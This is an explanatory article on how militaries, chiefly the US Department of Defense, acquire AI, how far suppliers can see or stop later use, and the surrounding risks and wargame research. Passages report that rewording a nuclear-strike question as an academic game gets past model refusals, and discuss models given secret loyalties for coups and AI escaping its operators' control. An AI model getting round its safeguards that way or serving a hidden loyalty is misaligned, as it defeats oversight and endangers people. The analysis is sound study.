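# Military AI acquisition and the uncertainty about how its controllers will use it

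## What does a military acquire when it buys an AI system, and who then controls it?

Military AI acquisition is how armed forces and security services commission, buy, download or rent access to artificial intelligence. The products include software that finds vehicles in satellite images, chatbots that draft memos and programs that fly uncrewed aircraft. Unlike most weapons, which have a fairly narrow set of uses, a growing share of military AI can be used for many purposes, and the company that made it often has no way of knowing what the buyer does with it.

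That makes the controller important, meaning the party that decides when and for what to use an acquired system, such as a defence ministry, a commander or a head of government. Nobody outside the controller's chain of command, and sometimes nobody inside it, can guarantee what the controller will later do. The best documented buyer is the US Department of Defense ("the Department" below), because two lawsuits, one filed by the AI company Anthropic and the other by journalists, made many of its papers public in 2026. Since September 2025 the Department has also called itself the Department of War.

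### Systems built for one job, and models built for none in particular

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims to produce purpose-built, AI-enabled drones that fly missions alongside crewed squadrons. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts the programme's forecast cost at $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029. A rival who learns that the Air Force owns such drones knows roughly what they are for, but not when they will fly or against whom.

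A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without its maker having built it for any one of them. For example, Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses that US national security agencies make of its language model, Claude, which can also edit a travel memo. An observer who knows only that a ministry has bought access to Claude or a similar model can therefore infer very little about what the ministry will use it for.

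In practice the two kinds mix. Project Maven began in 2017 as a purpose-built pilot for finding people and objects in drone and satellite footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the data company Palantir that also draws on phone locations, social media and radar, and now includes general-purpose language models. General-purpose models can also be built into specialized systems. In January 2026 the Department opened a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms, and Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry plans to use a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to turn spoken commands into machine instructions.

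### Who has bought what

Price turns out to be a poor guide to how many uses a system has. The Army's 2025 contract with Palantir for data integration, analytics and AI tools is worth up to $10 billion, and the Department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029. The general-purpose models came far cheaper. On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. That makes $800 million at the very most, less than a tenth of the Palantir ceiling, for the products with the widest range of possible uses. (A ceiling caps what the Department may spend; it does not show what the Department has paid. Agencies with intelligence missions may also classify their AI spending, so any public total is partial.)

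The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal that the Department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million Department personnel had used it after five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the portal at the end of August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The user count probably overstates how deeply personnel use the portal. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox or build agents, and that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a private Claude subscription.

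Classified networks matter more for this question. In May 2026 the Department signed agreements with SpaceX (whose AI arm makes Grok), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, and it soon added Oracle. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* gives the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at impact levels 6 and 7, which hold some of the most sensitive military information. Reflection AI had not yet released a model, so an agreement alone does not show that a company's model is running on these networks. The strongest evidence of use is for ChatGPT and Grok. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael described both to reporters as running in Maven.

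Claude is not on that list. In late 2024 it became available on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret". Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, this made it the first large language model inside classified systems. After a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the Department excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". By October 2026, the Department had stopped using the company's products, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

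There is much less public evidence about other states. Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) describes large US technology companies quietly helping the Israeli military track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, so in this case too the controller and the supplier were under different governments. The evidence for China is indirect. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Department had listed as Chinese Military Companies. This suggests that firms close to the Chinese armed forces wanted an American model, but it does not establish what those forces have bought or run. Chinese developers also distribute open models widely, and an army can download one without signing a contract that outsiders could later find.

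### One purchase, from contract to use

How Claude reached the Department shows who the parties are and the limits of what each one knows. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's suit.

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic, the supplier, went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. These partners, of which Palantir is the best known, are integrators, firms that build a supplier's model into a larger system that the military uses. Anthropic's usage policy, its written rules on what its model may do, was therefore an agreement with the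 partners. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The $200 million agreement of July 2025 came on top of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, shows that all four companies agreed to do much more than deliver software. They would build prototypes, brief the Department on coming models and join its tabletop exercises, and they could receive briefings on missions and threats in return. A later amendment lets OpenAI place its own engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, where they would work alongside the operator.

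The cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They feed it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which then goes through the same approval.

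TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report that relays the BBC's sources, describes how Maven is used. Analysts work through satellite images and drone video there, and the data then go to Claude and other language models, which help to pick out possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Helen Toner of Georgetown University described such operators to the Altoona Mirror as "sitting in command centers behind monitors". An integrator's software, an analyst and a commander therefore sit between the supplier's model and an order to strike, and the model's use can change at any of these points without anyone reopening the contract.

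Overseers know the least about the AI systems a military buys. Toh and Ayoub find that Congress and the public often lack even basic information about which systems the Department is adopting and whether they work. The Department has halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. OpenAI's contract amendment of February 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full before releasing the document.

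It is hard for outsiders to tell even when this purchase ended. Michael said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". The BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work, and to support operations against Iran, until the week before the Department announced that it had stopped. Both accounts may be true if the Department stopped using Claude in Maven early and kept using it elsewhere, but outsiders can't check this.

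### What the supplier can see, change or stop

How much a supplier can still do after the sale depends on who runs the machines. Contracts also matter, but their effect depends heavily on whether the supplier can monitor compliance.

OpenAI says that its agreement is for a service it hosts itself, with models that run only in the cloud. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers (programs that monitor requests and can block them), which it may update at will. It also says that its cleared employees stay involved and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. If all that is true, OpenAI can see at least some of the use and can stop part of it. But the same contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*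 that nobody outside knows which clause takes precedence when a classifier blocks something lawful. In a better-documented civilian case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the agency to make the model usable for that work. A supplier's settings can therefore affect a government's daily work, and the supplier can also loosen them.

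Claude Gov is an example of the second form, a model that runs on the customer's classified network. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The Department at first justified the exclusion partly by claiming that Anthropic had a back door, but it retreated from that claim in court. Before deployment, the supplier decides how to train the model, and any reluctance it trains in will be present in the customer's copy. After deployment, it can only decline to provide the next version.

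In the third form, the buyer holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is free to modify them. Nvidia's Nemotron models are the example among the May 2026 agreements. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that because these models are open, users can inspect them and modify them for particular defence tasks. A buyer with that freedom can also train away refusals or copy the model to another network without the developer knowing. Having a copy on its own servers does not automatically give a buyer these rights. How many rights the Department should demand is unsettled enough that it issued separate guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) examines that guidance.

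| Form of delivery | Supplier can see | Supplier can change | Supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service hosted by the supplier (OpenAI's account of its deal) | Use that passes its classifiers and cleared staff | Its filters, at any time | Single requests; the whole service, if the contract permits |
| Model on a classified network (Claude Gov) | No prompts and no risk scores | Only the next version | Nothing already deployed |
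| Weights held by the buyer (open models such as Nemotron) | Nothing, unless the buyer tells it | Nothing in the buyer's copy | Nothing, beyond enforcing a licence |

The first column probably matters most for anyone outside the government. A supplier that hosts the service may be able to give a second account of what happened, whereas in the other two arrangements the controller and its contractors hold all the records. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

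### When, for what, and under whom

Three things stay open after any of these purchases, and they come apart more than one might expect.

One uncertainty is when a system will be used. On 27 February 2026, the Department gave itself six months to remove Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the model was still in place when a war began, whatever the Department had intended when it brought the model in.

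The system's purpose is also uncertain. The July 2025 agreements are for prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which covers almost everything a military does. Later versions added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. A state could know the exact day a rival would start using a system and still not know whether it would sort supply orders or select targets.

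Control of a system can change hands after the military buys it. Maven has already passed through three presidential terms, and its spending plan runs to 2029, when a new president takes office. Replicator, a drone initiative from the Biden years, now belongs to a new group under Special Operations Command. A controller can also change its mind without any change of personnel. The Department cleared Anthropic for secret work while the company's usage restrictions were in force, then from autumn 2025 insisted that the company remove them.

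Whether the system does what its operator tells it to do is a separate question, and US judges have spent much of 2026 on it. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a different statute from the one before the California court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If engineers made the model carry out every instruction exactly, it would be just as uncertain who would give the instructions, when, and for what purpose, and the change would remove one possible obstacle to a bad instruction.

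The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Department sought models with "minimal refusal rates" in a draft contract. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Department says no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed version, but later withdrew that confirmation. The clause makes sense as a demand for reliability, since a planning tool that refuses requests during a battle could lead to deaths. But it would also have left the controller freer to choose how to use the models.

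## Why does acquisition for military use raise the stakes?

Uncertainty about how a buyer will use a general-purpose model matters more when the buyer is a military, because a military may lawfully kill people, does much of its work in secret, and has rivals that will act on their guesses about its plans. A supplier can't foresee every way a bank will use a model either, but few people outside the bank need to care.

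Military acquisition makes uncertainty about how AI will be used more dangerous for five reasons. Observers learn little about a controller's purpose from the purchase, and they have few ways to check afterwards. Mistakes can kill people. A large enough lead in AI might also shift power between states, and AI could take over the work of people who can now refuse a leader's orders. The last two concerns rest more on argument than on evidence, because they depend on AI far more capable than any that armies have visibly used.

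### What rivals can learn from a purchase

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is planning a large cyber attack. It then learns that the neighbour's defence ministry has bought a general-purpose model. A ministry that was planning an attack would want the model, but so would one that only wanted to clear a backlog of supply paperwork. If both were equally likely to buy it, the government should keep its estimate at 20%. But the ministry could now do more damage if it is planning an attack.

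GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, shows how wide the range of uses has become. *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI had reserved this rating for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra also does ordinary office work for ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI makes the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Because only safeguards and an access list separate the two versions, a foreign intelligence service could discover that a ministry had Astra and still not know whether it had the full cyber capabilities.

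Inspectors could sometimes identify older weapons with an instrument. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They point out that nobody has a comparable test for AI, because methods for reading a model's internals are still too immature for experts to agree on the results. Even a perfect test of what a model can do wouldn't show how its controller plans to use it.

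Observers still have some clues, such as which units train with the system and what data they connect to it. But these clues come after the purchase, and armed forces usually try to hide them.

### Fewer outsiders can check

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employer who uses a model to rank job applicants must follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on record-keeping and human oversight, but a defence ministry that uses a similar model to rank targets is exempt. In April 2025 the White House budget office similarly excluded national security systems from memorandum M-25-21, which tells US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and to assess its effects.

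Armed forces have their own rules, which military lawyers, inspectors and legislative committees apply. But most of these people work inside the same government and under the same secrecy as the armed forces. Some of that secrecy is sensible, because an enemy who knows how a target-recognition model fails can hide from it.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* sets out the costs of securitisation, by which Leicht means the move of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles into the national security world. Once that happens, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know the secret capabilities, and can take choices about risk out of public debate by calling them matters of national security. Leicht also thinks governments can't reverse the process, because companies build their business on defence contracts and ministries hold on to their budgets.

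Writing in early 2025, he could still describe American defence contracts for AI as small and exploratory. The agreements of July 2025 and May 2026 have made that description out of date, but the redacted oversight section in OpenAI's contract fits his argument about secrecy fairly well. His claim about reversal is harder to judge, because the Department dropped Anthropic as a supplier but continued to acquire AI for military use.

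### Mistakes that kill, and tests that war cuts short

If a model helps an analyst pick the wrong building and a commander orders a strike on it, the harm to the people inside can't be corrected afterward the way a mistake in a travel memo can. Software companies often release a product early and fix what users complain about, but that method is a bad fit for targeting, where testing has to come before use.

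Testers can only try the uses they have thought of. The prompts the Department tried on Claude before deployment covered only the tasks they imitated. The owner of a general-purpose model can later use it for another task without buying anything new, and may have no test results for that task.

War probably increases the pressure to deploy less safe AI systems. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that time pressure and scarce resources in wartime reward whoever deploys quickly. If safety work slows deployment or reduces capability, then war favours the less safe system. They treat this as the most speculative part of their paper, and they note that commanders also want systems that behave predictably, which pushes the other way. Opportunities for haste are common. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024,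 the highest since the data begin in 1946.

Whether predictability or speed takes priority will vary from case to case. The Department's fear of a refusal mid-operation suggests that its concern for predictability is real. But it had halved its operational test office before the war with Iran began, so a ministry can decide that testing takes too long even without a war.

### When one state pulls far ahead

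In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an announcement by a leading AI company. Its next model could do the work of one million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. The example comes from Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd list five problems that it could create:

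- Wonder weapons: one state suddenly gains a decisive military advantage, for instance through a cyber attack so thorough that the victim can't retaliate.
- Systemic shifts in power: no single weapon decides anything, but AI changes economies, science and armed forces so much that the states that use it best pull ahead of the others.
- Non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, because a model guides them through steps that used to require years of training.
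- Artificial entities with agency, meaning AI systems that pursue aims of their own and escape the control of the people who run them.
- Instability on the way there, as governments race for AGI and misjudge one another, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

The controller's intentions matter most for wonder weapons and shifts in power. A state far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. The effect on everyone else would then depend on what that state's leaders want and on who leads it next. Rivals' fear of the worst is enough to cause instability, and some might consider a preventive attack. The dangers from non-experts and from AI with its own aims would remain even if every government had good intentions.

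*Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of a talk by Mitre, records his warning that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. A government that rushes to build the decisive weapon before its rival does will frighten the rival. If it publishes its models to show that it has nothing to hide, it also makes them available to the non-experts.

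Nobody has seen a wonder weapon of this kind. Astra's rating makes the cyber version less hypothetical than it was when Mitre testified, but a disarming attack would take far more than a model that can break into well-defended systems. The attacker would have to disable many separate systems at nearly the same time, including some that aren't connected to any network, and be confident beforehand that it would miss none that mattered. A gradual shift in power seems more plausible because it doesn't require such perfection, though it would also give other states more time to respond.

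### Leaders who need fewer people

A leader who gives an unlawful order still needs people to carry it out. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI might remove the need for human cooperation.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others. *AI-enabled coups*, their own summary of the report, gives the examples of military force, which requires personnel, and government action, which relies on civil servants. These people can refuse to cooperate. But they predict that AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and will be able to replace much of this workforce. A leader with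 enough of these systems would no longer need the consent of the people they replaced, and power would depend on whom the systems obey.

Davidson and his colleagues see three ways for that to go wrong. An institution could openly build AI systems loyal to its leader. Someone involved in making the systems could give them a secret loyalty that would be hard to detect. Or a few people in a government or an AI company could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. The researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are not safe from them.

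Military use raises the stakes because military buyers pay partly for obedience. The "minimal refusal rates" of the draft OpenAI contract would be disastrous in a system ordered to help with a coup. In principle, developers could train a model to follow only lawful orders, but during an attempted coup people disagree about which orders are lawful. Soldiers can at least stall, talk to each other and wait for a court. All copies of a model share the same training, so a hidden loyalty in one would be present in all of them.

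No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument could fail at several points. AI may never replace enough soldiers and officials to matter. Courts, legislatures and separate branches of the armed forces may have AI systems of their own, in which case nobody would have exclusive access. Still, the argument explains why it is harder to know under whose orders AI will be used than it is for artillery, which needs a crew who can refuse to fire.

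### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

If a controller consults a language model in a crisis, that adds to the uncertainty about what the controller will do, because nobody can be sure what the model will recommend. Researchers have studied this by having models play state leaders in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all run by the same model. Over 14 turns, each nation chose among 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios, running each combination ten times. All five models escalated, often in jumps that the researchers could not predict. Models with safety training rarely used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without any conflict, nuclear attacks made up about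 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario. For GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, the figure was about 7%, and one stated reason was "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are long out of date, but the difference between the trained and untrained versions still matters when a buyer has the weights and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

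The most cited study of more recent models is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

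Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, came into use in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that can destroy a country. The models differed a good deal, as the results from Payne show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
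|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Payne's program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate the confusion of war.)

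No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Nuclear moves led the opponent to step back only 25% of the time.

The rules of the game favour escalation, so it would be a mistake to read these results as evidence of "bloodthirsty" AI. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) recounts that the results led to headlines describing AI that way.

The side that picks the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and wins outright if it gains enough, so a model that plays to win should escalate. Payne's instructions also encouraged escalation. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and in some scenarios he told the player that "this opportunity may not come again". So when the models talked about closing windows of opportunity, which Payne counts as support for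 theories about why rising and declining powers fight, Claude, at least, was partly repeating its instructions.

The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is harder to dismiss. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It also went from losing every game against another model to winning most of its games. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, and 21 games is a small sample. Even so, a ministry that had tested this model only in crises without deadlines would have expected a cautious adviser, and might have got a very aggressive one as a deadline approached.

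A larger study without a territory rule produced much lower figures. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, turned them into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording, and put each prompt to eight models five times. The models only had to recommend one option from a list. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

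For a buyer, the inconsistency may matter more than the averages. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and it is hard to see what could justify that variation. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences between countries may be strategically sensible.

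The language and framing of a prompt can also change a model's response. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the winning move. Some recommended a launch far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A controller could therefore get around the refusals by rewording the question.

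Other set-ups have produced restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players into a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They expected the players to escalate because they had read Rivera's and Payne's work. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. This surprised League and Dawson enough that they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

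These experiments cannot show how a real commander would behave. The models in Rivera's and Payne's games decided alone, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments don't measure whether a commander would reject a model's advice or come to rely on it so much that the model in effect decides, a danger that Rivera and colleagues raise. A commander also knows that the deaths would be real. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the researcher Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation because they hide the moral consequences of war. If he is right, some of the escalation in these studies comes from the abstraction and would be weaker in a real command post.

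### Lindsay's objection, and the case for buying

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks much of the alarm is hype. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He complains that stories about AGI contradict themselves, with AI bringing both perfect knowledge and total confusion, and that the companies and defence offices that tell these stories stand to gain from them.

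Lindsay mainly argues that people must still judge what a war is for and what it is worth, as they did in the Bronze Age, even though sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data. He also thinks that the more an army automates, the more it depends on people and institutions. He worries about ordinary failures, such as overconfidence in automated systems, long wars that AI fails to win, and officers who lose the skills they no longer practise.

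Lindsay may well be right about AGI, which he defines as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, but most of the argument in this section doesn't depend on such a system. Even Mitre's million programmers would only have to be good at programming. A ministry using today's models can hide its purposes, escape outside checks and kill the wrong people, and the failures Lindsay lists strengthen the worry about lethal mistakes.

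Lindsay's objection bears more directly on coups. His claim that automated forces depend more on people challenges the scenario of Davidson and colleagues. His point about judgement does not, because in that scenario the leader supplies the judgement and the machines supply the labour. If automated forces do depend more on people, a leader would still need technicians, data workers and repair crews, who could refuse as the Alpha unit did. However, they might be a smaller group than an army, and easier to watch or pay off. How many people an automated force needs is a practical question, and the answer could change as the technology does.

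Supporters of military AI argue that some of its unknown later uses will be better than what armies do now. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war more closely than soldiers do, partly because a machine would not shoot first out of fear. More accurate identification of targets could save lives, but the number of deaths also depends on how often the controller decides to strike. If an army halves the number of civilians it kills per strike and then carries out three times as many strikes, it kills 50% more civilians. More accurate identification also helps a government that wants to find its critics. The benefit therefore depends on how the controller uses the system, which nobody can guarantee.

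Refusing to buy is also risky, because a state that abstains may have to fight a war it did not start, with poorer information and slower decisions than a rival that did buy. If careful suppliers won't sell to its defence ministry, the ministry can turn to less careful ones or download an open model. These are good reasons to acquire some military AI, above all for defensive jobs such as finding flaws in one's own software before an attacker does, but much weaker reasons to buy any system on any terms. A ministry can also choose narrower systems, test them for longer, or let someone outside the chain of command keep records of their use. The rival's ministry can make the same argument for buying, so two governments that want only to defend themselves may each keep buying because the other does.

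## What do contracts and law guarantee about later use?

In the United States, contracts and law guarantee little about later use. Most publicly known contract terms forbid the Department only what the law already forbids, and Congress has passed few laws about what the military may do with AI. A supplier can get firmer limits if the buyer agrees, but since January 2026 the Department's officials have been under orders not to agree.

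### How the route of purchase affects the supplier's rights

Companies limit the government's use of their products all the time. As Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology, whether an AI supplier can do so depends on the acquisition pathway (the procedure through which the government buys), the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate. The common pathways differ a good deal:

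- Commercial purchase. Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, an agency buys software on roughly the terms other customers get. The supplier's usage policy is the starting point, and an agency that wants wider rights has to bargain and often pay for them.
- An add-on to software the agency already licenses, such as Microsoft Copilot. The terms of the larger licence apply, and the agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change them.
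- An order under a master agreement of the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the civilian government's buying. The agency inherits whatever GSA accepted, and it generally can't override a usage policy that is part of the agreement.
- A negotiated purchase under Part 15 of the same rulebook. The agency can bargain over everything, including usage rights, but the process is slow and agencies often avoid it for AI.
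- An "other transaction" agreement, which the Department uses for research and prototypes. The rulebook doesn't apply, so the terms are whatever the parties write down. The four awards of July 2025 took this form.

The type of contract matters most when the two sides are in dispute. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim compensation later, while the government can end the contract whenever it likes. The law behind that claims process does not cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier with one of those has only the remedies it negotiated.

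It also matters who signed, since a usage policy agreed only with an integrator, as Anthropic's first was, may not bind the Department.

### The order to buy for "any lawful use"

In the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the buyer use a system for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. It removes the room to bargain that a supplier would have under an "other transaction" agreement.

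Hegseth also wrote that the Department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This may go further than the clause. A company can delete a rule from a contract and still deliver a model that refuses the task, because it trained the model with that rule in mind. Tillipman thinks the wording can reasonably cover such refusals, along with filters the supplier runs. The wording could also be read more narrowly, as covering only written policies. The request for "minimal refusal rates" in the draft contract with OpenAI fits her reading better.

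President Trump went further on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its filters, since a filter that blocks a lawful request prevents use in a small way.

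GSA proposed something similar for civilian agencies. The March draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, it would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Companies objected, and GSA postponed the clause to a later update of its master agreements, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a new version on 17 June.

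GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ends a contract for cause. The law firm PilieroMazza says the new clause covers only contracts in which a large language model processes government data. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. So between March and June the civilian proposal became more favourable to suppliers, while the rules for military buyers became less so.

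### What OpenAI and the Department agreed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, within hours of the Department announcing that it would exclude Anthropic. It published some of the terms the next day. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal had been "rushed". The table sets out the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

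| Subject | What the public terms bar | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Use in general | Unlawful purposes | Every lawful purpose not listed below |
| Autonomous weapons | Letting the system "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Any weapon for which no rule requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |
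| Private information | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons, and handling that breaks the listed surveillance laws | Monitoring under some constraint |
| Domestic policing | Anything beyond what the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police, and other laws permit | The exceptions in those laws |
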